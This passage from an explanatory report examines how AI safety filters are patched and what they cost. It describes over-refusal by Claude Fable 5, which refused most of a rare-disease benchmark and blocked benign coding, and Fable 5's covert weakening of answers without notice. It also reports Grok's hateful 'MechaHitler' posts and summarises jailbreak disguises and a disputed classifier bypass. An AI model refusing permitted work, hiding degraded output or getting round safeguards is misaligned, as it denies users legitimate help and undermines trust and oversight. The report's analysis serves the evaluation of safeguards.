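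The software uses the F1 score to select the next step. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked requests that were attacks, and 100 is perfect. A new version is ready if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new examples. In the remaining cases, SESG runs the corrective training, which penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. Staff take over after a second failure.

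Ming and colleagues follow six threats in detail. Three are ways to disguise harmful requests, and three are subjects the classifier had not learned to block.

| Threat, in order of training | F1 before any updates | F1 after its own round | F1 after all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese disguise | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
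| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play disguise | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical disguise | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The classifier's scores on older threats barely fell as new ones arrived. Small losses could have added up, because the 5-point limit compares each version only with the one before it. Scores on six general safety benchmarks also ended close to or above where they started, although one fell by 4 points in the gambling round before mostly recovering. In the fifth round, the corrective training improved the scores on all the threats the classifier had already trained on, but lowered the score on the mathematical disguise, which it had not yet trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7.

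The table probably exaggerates the improvement on everyday traffic. Sangfor drew the test sets from live requests, and they include attacks its filter had missed and harmless messages it had wrongly flagged. Including these known mistakes makes the filter's starting scores worse. The set for dangerous safety advice is also small, with 128 harmful examples and 56 harmless ones.

Ming and colleagues report false positive rates for two of the six threats. The share of harmless test requests blocked fell from 17.8% to 1.5% for gambling and from 66.9% to 1.7% for role-play. Sangfor chose many of these requests because they were hard to classify, so the percentages don't measure how often the filter blocks ordinary customers' requests.

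Ming and colleagues also tested the final version on published attacks of the same three disguised kinds, none of which had been used in training. Its F1 scores were 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These scores are inflated because the sets contain no harmless requests, so the classifier could not raise a false alarm. They correspond to catching about 89%, 94% and 86% of the attacks. This is still good evidence that the classifier learned more than the wording of Sangfor's examples, though as many as one attack in seven got through.

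From April to June 2026, SESG handled 14 of the 15 new threats that Sangfor needed to address. The other was an attack in a language with little training text. SESG failed on it twice, then passed it to staff. According to Ming and colleagues, the training data was poor because the language models that write the examples are weak in such languages. An operator using the same method would need human speakers of those languages for such cases. SESG also covers only single requests or one question and answer, so it would not learn an attack that develops over a long conversation.

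Fourteen threats in two months is about twice the rate of three or four a month that Sangfor's staff used to manage. Output rose less than the speed of each round because, Ming and colleagues say, the pace now depends on how quickly threats are discovered and pass the release review. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the weeks a customer might suffer from an attack before anyone confirms it, or the time a finished classifier might wait for approval.

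Sangfor can also look for harmful subjects that nobody has reported. Its software compares each conversation with the ten closest matches in the training data and sets the conversation aside if it is unusually different from them. Staff review these conversations only when at least 30 similar ones have accumulated, so a rare attack could go unnoticed. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each threat before training starts, partly because attackers could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

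### Other update methods and Anthropic's timings

Retraining a whole classifier for every threat is practical at 1.7 billion parameters but would cost more with a larger classifier. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate small specialist for each new threat and leaving the existing ones unchanged. This avoids the risk that further training on a shared classifier will make it worse at detecting older threats. However, the router that chooses which specialist examines a request also needs updating, and a specialist is no use if the router sends the attack to a different one.

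*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that stores information about attacks in databases and updates them automatically, for example weekly or monthly. The filter searches for new public collections of jailbreaks and uses their popularity as a rough guide to quality. This could work well against attacks that already circulate widely, but it would work poorly against one that a customer reported yesterday, because popular collections are unlikely to include it.

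Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 after the Amazon report took longer than Sangfor's. Anthropic announced an improved classifier on 30 June 2026, 18 days after the US government's order. It says the new version blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report, so it is comparable to Peng and colleagues' result on unaltered attacks. Anthropic gives no figure for modified versions. The 18 days also included reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so they don't show how long the training took.

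The later revision of Fable 5's biology classifier took several weeks and had the opposite aim of letting more requests through. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts on the new rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research with dangerous uses. In Anthropic's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker fallback model.

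## What a patch costs users and operators

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones would block 990 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about 2% of its blocks would be correct, even though it judges at least 99% of each kind of request correctly, because there are almost 10,000 times as many harmless requests as harmful ones.

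The operator can change these numbers by moving the filter's blocking threshold. The other rows of this table are also invented, but they follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 995 | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| Original | 990 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| Looser | 950 | 10,000 | 8.7% |
| Very loose | 800 | 1,000 | 44% |

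Moving from the original threshold to the looser one lets through 40 more harmful requests a day and spares 40,000 harmless ones, or 1,000 for each extra miss. Moving from the original threshold to the very strict one catches 5 more harmful requests a day but blocks another 150,000 harmless ones, or 30,000 for each extra catch. An operator worried about rude answers would probably reject that trade-off, but one worried about a recipe for a biological weapon might accept it. So a 98% share of mistaken blocks does not by itself show that a filter is a bad choice.

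The share of correct blocks also depends on how many people are attacking. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, the original filter would be right in about two-thirds of its blocks. A patch can therefore look accurate during a wave of attacks and much less accurate afterward.

An operator with numbers like these shouldn't suspend an account over a single block. It also can't check every block by hand, because at one minute each that would take about 850 hours of work a day.

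False alarms disrupt long tasks more often than short questions. If a coding assistant's work passes through the filter 100 times and each check has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. Real errors are concentrated among people whose work regularly resembles an attack, so they aren't independent, and the average rate is even less informative.

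### Computing cost and delay

The operator also has to run the filter on all 10 million requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested Anthropic's filter, which places one classifier before the model and another after it. The classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In automated tests, they reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and caused an additional 0.38% of real traffic to be refused.

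Most of that computing goes to obviously harmless requests. A two-stage design saves much of it by screening every request with a filter that needs little computing and sending only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the opening example, the first filter would pass on about 51,000 requests, roughly 0.5% of the traffic. If the second classifier confirmed 98% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms, the system would block 970 harmful requests and only 2,500 harmless ones. About 28% of its blocks would then be correct, compared with 2% using the first filter alone.

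*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which uses this design. Its second-stage classifier, which takes more compute than the first, reads an answer together with the conversation that led to it. With the lighter first stage and other savings, the system used a fortieth of the compute needed to run such a classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. On 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 extra refusals at the 2025 rate. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different traffic. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic's researchers.

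Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September update of Fable 5, describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. A probe reads numbers that the main model has already computed for the request, so screening all traffic takes little extra computation. Anything the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model, and both results determine whether the conversation is blocked.

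The delay a filter adds depends on where it runs. If an input check must finish before the model starts, the user waits for the whole check. The operator can run both at once and discard the answer if the check fails, which hides the delay but wastes computing on discarded answers. An output check that needs the complete answer causes a more noticeable delay, because the operator can't show the text as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier avoids this by checking the answer as it grows, so it can stop the model partway through. If a blocked request goes to a fallback model, the user must also wait for that model to answer.

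Wang and colleagues' survey compares jailbreak filters on security, efficiency and utility (how well the system still serves harmless requests). This is a sensible way to choose a filter, since one that blocked nearly everything would look excellent if judged on security alone.

### What safety instructions gain and cost

A patch in the system prompt needs no second model, but the main model has to process it with every request. A 300-token patch would add 3 billion tokens a day to the example service. At $10 per million input tokens, Anthropic's launch price for Fable 5, this would cost a customer $30,000 a day. Providers usually charge less for text they have already processed, so the actual bill would be smaller.

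Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 also reports how models behave with and without the Claude.ai app's system prompt. The company ran both tests with the classifiers off. One set of prompts asks for help with something harmful, and the other asks harmless questions about sensitive subjects, in seven languages.

| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully, without prompt | With prompt | Harmless requests refused, without prompt | With prompt |
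|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

For Fable 5.1, the prompt removed about nine in ten of the harmful answers, and the model began to refuse about 1 in 300 of the harmless questions. Anthropic credits the prompt's safety instructions. This is much better evidence than Arif and colleagues' test of the vague instruction "Generate safe responses" on older models, although it measures a long production prompt rather than a single added sentence. Anthropic also grades strictly, and many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included procedural detail meant to reduce the risks. The refusal rates should be lower on everyday traffic, where fewer questions touch on sensitive subjects.

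### What limits on actions cost

Fixed limits on what an assistant can do don't depend on recognising harmful text, but they also interfere with legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Permission Denied*, using 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as a coding agent. Each combination attempted 89 programming tasks three times under three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had full control of its computer. The second removed administrator rights, and the third also limited network access to an approved list and made most of the file system read-only.

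All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more per task under the strictest rules, but the size of each effect varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points and its cost per task rose by 21.4%, while Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. An operator that tracked only completed tasks would miss the large increase in Grok's costs.

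Even the milder restriction, removing administrator rights, could substantially lower a model's success rate. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% without those rights, and to 53.9% when its access to files and the network was also limited.

Davidovich and colleagues showed that 82 of the 89 tasks could still be solved under the strictest rules, while the other 7 required something the rules forbade. The agents weren't told about the restrictions and discovered them only when a command failed. Most of the extra failures came from agents running out of time or finishing with a wrong solution. An operator might therefore recover some of the loss by explaining the limits to the agent, though the experiment didn't test this. The reported losses are slightly too large, because the automatic checker rejected some valid solutions on two tasks.

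For the invoice assistant, a list of approved payees would probably disrupt its work much less, because most of its job is paying known suppliers. But invoices from new suppliers would have to wait for someone to approve them.

### Claude Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much larger safety margin than it had used for any previous model, and the safeguards blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic later said that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it chose to let people use the model for other subjects in the meantime. The safeguards took staff as well as computing power. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving people from other teams.

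The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to collect the model's answers to train a competing one. A blocked request went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false positives. This was a loss for any company that had chosen Claude on the condition that nobody kept its data, even if the classifiers never blocked one of its requests.

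Anthropic reported at launch, based on early data, that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The figure doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones among the remaining sessions. It is also an average, and people with biology questions had a very different experience from people asking for help with a letter.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tests Fable 5 on eight collections of medical and biological questions, scoring answers against fixed keys and counting refusals separately from mistakes. The model refused a substantial share of the questions in six of the eight collections.

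| Test | Questions | Share that Fable 5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions with images) | 400 | 8.0% |
| MedXpertQA (text only) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| PathVQA (microscope images of tissue) | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

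The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, because all three correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 failed to answer correctly. Fable 5's refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how a drug acts on a receptor, which is closer to what a weapons developer might ask than a question about a particular patient. That doesn't explain the results on RareBench, where Fable 5 refused nearly every case. The few it answered included some of autoimmune disease in adults and two of Marfan syndrome, but it refused a third Marfan case. Removing the clinical role-play from the wording reversed only 9.3% of the refusals.

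Okonkwo and colleagues received refusals instead of answers from Opus 4.8, and they conclude that the promised fallback to that model did not work. The refusals may only reflect how they accessed the model they were testing, because Anthropic's launch tests used a mode that blocks requests without forwarding them to another model.

Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA with refusals counted as wrong, and 96.6% on the questions it answered. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on the whole test. If Opus 4.8 had answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and done as well on them as it did overall, the combined score would have been about 96.3%. For questions of this difficulty, a fallback model recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to false positives. It helps less with work that only the stronger model can do, which is often why people pay for that model.

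### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had one more safeguard at launch. When it detected a request related to building advanced AI models, it deliberately weakened the answer without giving notice. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. On the example service, that would be 3,000 requests a day.

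AI researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called the hidden limit "appalling", and people who usually support Anthropic's approach to safety objected too. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic says it hid the safeguard so that it could release it quickly with very few false positives. It explains that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower. Attackers who see a block learn to reword the request, but they may not realise that a safeguard caused a poor answer.

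When a patch weakens an answer without telling the user, a harmless user may spend days building on that answer, whereas a visible block would let them rephrase the request, switch models or complain. They also won't report a false positive they don't know about, so the operator loses a main source of evidence about its mistakes, and a low false positive rate becomes harder to verify. Users who know that hidden limits exist also have reason to doubt answers that haven't been weakened.

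After the change, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of restriction.

### The export controls and the coding classifier

The dispute over Amazon's report began two days later. The US government's order of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July, so for 19 days users could not use it even for harmless requests.

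Security experts disputed that there had been a jailbreak to fix. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, read the research paper behind the order after Anthropic sent it to her privately. She writes in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it bypassed a guardrail. She also argues that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software.

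Others who knew of Amazon's concerns did call it a jailbreak. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites several people who said the technique got Fable 5 to write "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate a flaw. Defenders use these programs to understand and repair flaws, but attackers can use them too. Anthropic accepted that the technique had bypassed its classifier but maintained that the result was routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

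Part of this disagreement is about the filter's purpose. If an operator deliberately blocks some harmless requests, a user who gets around the block has beaten the safeguard without doing anything dangerous. Counting every such case as a security failure would push the operator to defend blocks on harmless requests. The severity criteria described earlier avoid this because they start with what an attacker gains.

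Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised it and told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued access to the model, but weaker evidence about the disputed technique, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed.

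The patch that Anthropic announced on 30 June blocked the reported technique in 99% of cases and had roughly the effect she had predicted. It also flagged more harmless coding requests, but Anthropic didn't publish how many more. Those flags were errors by the company's own standard, because its policy for the classifiers lists debugging, secure coding and fixing known flaws as benign uses that they are not intended to block.

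Even a small increase in wrongly blocked requests could affect many people. If 2 million of the example service's daily requests were ordinary coding and the patch wrongly blocked another 0.2% of them, 4,000 more requests would fail each day. Anthropic had found in its tests that weaker models could do everything the technique got Fable 5 to do, so the patch probably prevented little harm directly. Its main benefit may have been helping to end the suspension.

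### The biology classifier, and what changed in Fable 5.1

Anthropic announced the rewritten biology classifier, with its reported 85% drop in fallbacks, on 7 August. The new rules allow much more everyday use, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results, and health professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so the company acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

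A better classifier could not remove some of those remaining blocks, because the same request can come from a drug company or from someone planning harm, and the text may not show which. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. For such cases, Anthropic is developing programmes that give verified researchers wider access. These researchers would have fewer requests blocked, but they would have to pass identity checks and wait for approval.

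The 85% figure is hard to judge because Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for either version. Moving the threshold would also reduce fallbacks, but the classifier would then miss more attacks, as the table at the start of this section shows. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dangerous ones. Retraining on more detailed rules could well have that effect, but the fallback figure isn't enough to confirm it.

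Programmers waited until 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* describes the same 60% as a reduction in false positives. These are different measures, because an operator can also reduce interventions by allowing requests it used to block on purpose, and those blocks were not false positives.

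Anthropic's Fable 5.1 now lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which the company regards as mainly useful to defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software runs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. The classifier also blocks less of the work that the policy had always meant to allow. Anthropic took samples of cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had. The language model's judgement of what is defensive isn't perfect, but Anthropic tested both versions on the same sessions.

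There is also some evidence that the change did not simply let more attacks through. Fable 5.1's classifiers scored close to perfect on Anthropic's own collection of harmful cybersecurity requests, and an automated attacker had about as much trouble with the new version as with the old one. These are still company tests, however, and even a perfect score on a fixed collection doesn't show how many unfamiliar attacks the classifiers would miss.

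Fable 5.1 still produces false positives on coding. It blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has kept a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks. Anthropic's published comparison is with Fable 5 at launch, so it doesn't show how much the 30 June patch increased false positives or how much of that increase remains.

Anthropic has lost some customer goodwill as a result. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic has also responded to complaints about data retention with a system that stores businesses' data in cloud infrastructure they control. ITPro reported in September that customers would get it later in the year, several months after the 30-day rule took effect.

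## What happens when patches pile up

When Fable 5 began to flag more harmless coding requests, Anthropic knew that its new classifier was responsible. An operator that has collected patches for a year may have dozens of filters, prompt instructions and limits in place, and the cause is much harder to find when several of them produce a fault together. The invoice assistant could run into trouble in at least five ways:

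| What goes wrong | Invented example | How the operator notices |
|---|---|---|
| False positives add up | Filters for urgent wording, new bank details and foreign accounts each block a few real suppliers | Total blocks keep rising although every patch passed its own test |
| Instructions conflict | One rule says to answer all suppliers' questions, another says never to discuss payment dates | The same question gets different answers on repeated runs |
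| Order matters | A privacy filter deletes account numbers before the fraud classifier can compare them | Results change when the operator rearranges the patches without rewording them |
| One patch hides another's failure | The list of approved payees stops every bad payment, so nobody notices that the email classifier has stopped working | Attacks get through in tests with the other patches switched off |
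| A rule outlives its model | An instruction to check every sum three times, written for an older model, slows down a new one that adds correctly | Removing the rule improves ordinary work and lets no more attacks through |

### How false positives add up

Suppose an operator has ten filters, each of which wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests. Together they wrongly block 0.2% if they all block the same requests, and 2.0% if no two filters block the same request. On the service with 10 million requests a day, that is between about 20,000 and 200,000 wrongly blocked requests daily.

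| Number of filters | Complete overlap | Independent errors | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.98% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 5.83% | 6.0% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so adding the rates gives a good estimate unless the filters tend to make the same mistakes. An operator that accepts any new filter with an error rate below 0.5% would approve all ten and could end up with four times that rate, so it also needs a limit on the total.

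Real filters can come close to the worst case. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot messages. The most effective pair together flagged 1.8%, close to the maximum of 2%. Of 344 harmful requests that the protected model would answer in at least one wording, the best single monitor missed 153 and the pair missed 108. When Karne loosened the single monitor until it also flagged 1.8% of harmless messages, it missed 116, so adding the second monitor caught only eight more harmful requests at the same false positive rate. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have by chance.

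Adding error rates can also be misleading when a patch changes the text that later patches or the model receive. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small open model from 2023, with four set to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. They tested each safeguard separately and estimated that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 83%. The combination may have done worse than expected because one safeguard was a system prompt that encouraged the model to refuse and another scrambled some characters in the request. The result is direct evidence of a harmful interaction, although a current model on everyday traffic would refuse far less.

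*CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, proposes a way to add layers without letting each one block requests. Using error rates from earlier research, it estimates that seven independent layers would block 7.8% of harmless requests, a rate it calls unacceptable for a public service. Instead, a flag from one layer would usually only raise a running risk score, which would bring the estimated rate below 3%. Nobody has yet confirmed these calculations on a working service. The score could also build up during a long, innocent conversation about eligibility for benefits.

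### Separate checks or one combined check

An operator can also put several rules into one filter. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, considered this in July 2024. Its testers had found problems in the chatbot's answers that the team didn't think it could fix by rewording the prompt, so it decided to have a model check each answer. Its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares three options:

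| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each check | Shows which check failed, and each can use a different model | Slower, costs more, and may exceed the provider's usage limits |
| One call that combines all the checks | Faster, and uses fewer tokens | Less transparent, and the complicated prompt may fail |
| A specially fine-tuned model | Accurate and tailored to the service | Needs a large training set, retraining and extra running costs |

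The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. The team's tests had shown good accuracy at a lower cost, but the record contains no figures. It postponed working out whether the order and relative importance of the checks made a difference, and how many harmless answers the combined check would block. The team was willing to let some inappropriate messages through because the pilot was closed to the general public.

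That seems a sensible choice for a small trial, but a combined check gets harder to manage as the team adds rules. A new rule can change how the model applies the others, so the team has to retest the whole prompt. When the check blocks a good answer, the team can't be sure which rule caused it. With separate checks, the team could see which one blocked the answer and remove it without touching the rest, but it would have to keep track of their combined false positives and pay for the extra calls.

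An operator can recover some transparency by making a combined check return the category of the suspected violation. *Safety is a given, cost savings are a bonus*, by engineers at LY Corporation, the company behind the messaging app LINE, notes that dedicated filters such as Llama Guard already do this. The engineers recommend keeping such checks out of the main model's system prompt, where a refusal usually leaves no record of which rule caused it. Sangfor avoids stacking filters by retraining a single classifier for each new threat.

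### How many instructions a model can follow

A combined check or a long system prompt also depends on the model following many instructions at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models with IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. When 500 words were required, the best model included 68% of them.

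The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then declined. GPT-4.1 lost accuracy steadily, while weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped sharply, then levelled off at a very low score. As the lists grew, models increasingly left words out instead of using a slightly wrong form. Longer lists could also slow responses, with o3 taking about 26 seconds for 10 words and 220 seconds for 250.

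Those limits are already out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. Its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that current models included all 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000 to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began leaving words out when asked for around 750, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of them when asked for up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize has not yet published a formal paper, and it acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction.

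Claude Opus 4.7 also refused some of the lists outright, which Arize hadn't planned to test. It was more likely to refuse longer lists, even when Arize had chosen harmless words. Arize thinks certain combinations of words trigger Anthropic's safety classifier. If so, an operator that keeps adding forbidden subjects to its own prompt could eventually trigger its vendor's classifier, though Arize did not test that case.

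In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had models write a short essay while following a set of rules. Some rules required or banned certain words, and including a word is fairly easy. The harder rules covered length, paragraphs and the exact closing sentence. Eliav counted the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
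| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Probability explains only part of the decline. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, will obey all 10 rules in 90% of its answers when given 10, but all 80 in only 45% when given 80. Sonnet 5's result with 10 rules fits a rate of about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, about 60% of its essays would have obeyed all 80 rules, but none did. So it must have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew. Eliav's paper has not been peer reviewed.

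*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found an even lower limit. The 15 models it tested could not reliably satisfy every constraint once there were more than five or six. Compliance with rules about structure fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about wording. The published limits therefore range from about 6 instructions to 5,000, so operators can't use them to set a safe number of patches. The limit depends heavily on how difficult the instructions are and whether one failure spoils the whole answer.

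These tests also differ from most safety prompts because every rule in the tests applies to every answer. In a safety prompt, the invoice assistant's rule about payment instructions in emails does not apply when a user asks for a meeting summary. *LIFT* (2026) is closer to a typical safety prompt because it gives models constraints that apply only to certain sections of a document. Constraints on other sections only mildly affected the leading models, but smaller models continued to get worse. This suggests that a strong model can cope with a long prompt if it is clear when each rule applies. A small model used as a filter may cope much less well.

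Evidence from real applications is less reassuring. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, AgentIF, that combines the actual system prompts of AI agents with users' requests. The best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions.

Moving an instruction can change how well a model follows it. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models favoured earlier instructions, most strongly when the prompt contained about 150 to 200 of them. But *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found this preference in Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later instructions. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving the whole list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. An operator that puts its most important rule first may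 therefore have to move it when switching models. *Instruction Capacity* found that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. But repeating every rule would make the prompt much longer.

### Conflicting instructions and the Grok failure

In July 2025, a few sentences in a prompt caused a public scandal. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users who mention it on the social network X, began publishing hateful posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a 7 July update to the software around the model had unexpectedly brought back a set of "deprecated instructions". The update was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

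xAI removed instructions one at a time and ran other experiments to find out which ones were responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. They told Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. By xAI's account, these instructions led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases for the sake of engaging the user. They also led it to reinforce hateful views that users had already expressed in the same thread.

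A Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces the full statement, including the other old instructions, one of which told Grok to stick strongly to its core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality. Grok could hardly do that while also reflecting the tone of a thread full of hate speech. Most of the revived instructions dealt with style, but one, which looks like a patch for an earlier mistake, forbade Grok to promise users that it would take actions such as changing their accounts.

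xAI's experiments provide direct evidence that the three instructions mattered, but the company didn't publish the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the instructions were harmful only in combination or whether one of them would have been enough. Musk gave a simpler explanation at the time, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This is compatible with xAI's account, since an instruction to match each post's tone would make a chatbot easier to lead.

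xAI says it tests its system prompt together with the model before a release. The old instructions got in through a change to other software, so testing the intended prompt would not have revealed them. An operator can guard against this by recording the complete text that reaches the model and comparing it with the approved version.

Many contradictions probably do no visible harm. Mason's *Arbiter* (2026) examined the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and found 21 places where instructions might interfere with one another. Four were direct contradictions. For example, the prompt told the model to "ALWAYS use" its to-do list tool, but the instructions for saving code changes said never to use it. Software could find 20 of the 21 by comparing the text, without running the model. But *Imperative Interference* (2026) notes that Mason's analysis did not measure how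 the model behaved. A capable model may treat the ban as an exception to the general rule, so any harm from these contradictions is an inference.

### Side effects and hidden faults in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic measured a side effect of an instruction it had added to Claude Code. The company was preparing the product for Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, so it limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing found no problem, and the instruction went live on 16 April.

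Users had been complaining about Claude Code since March, and Anthropic was already investigating. It removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, this time using a broader set of tests. In one test, the length limit reduced performance by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

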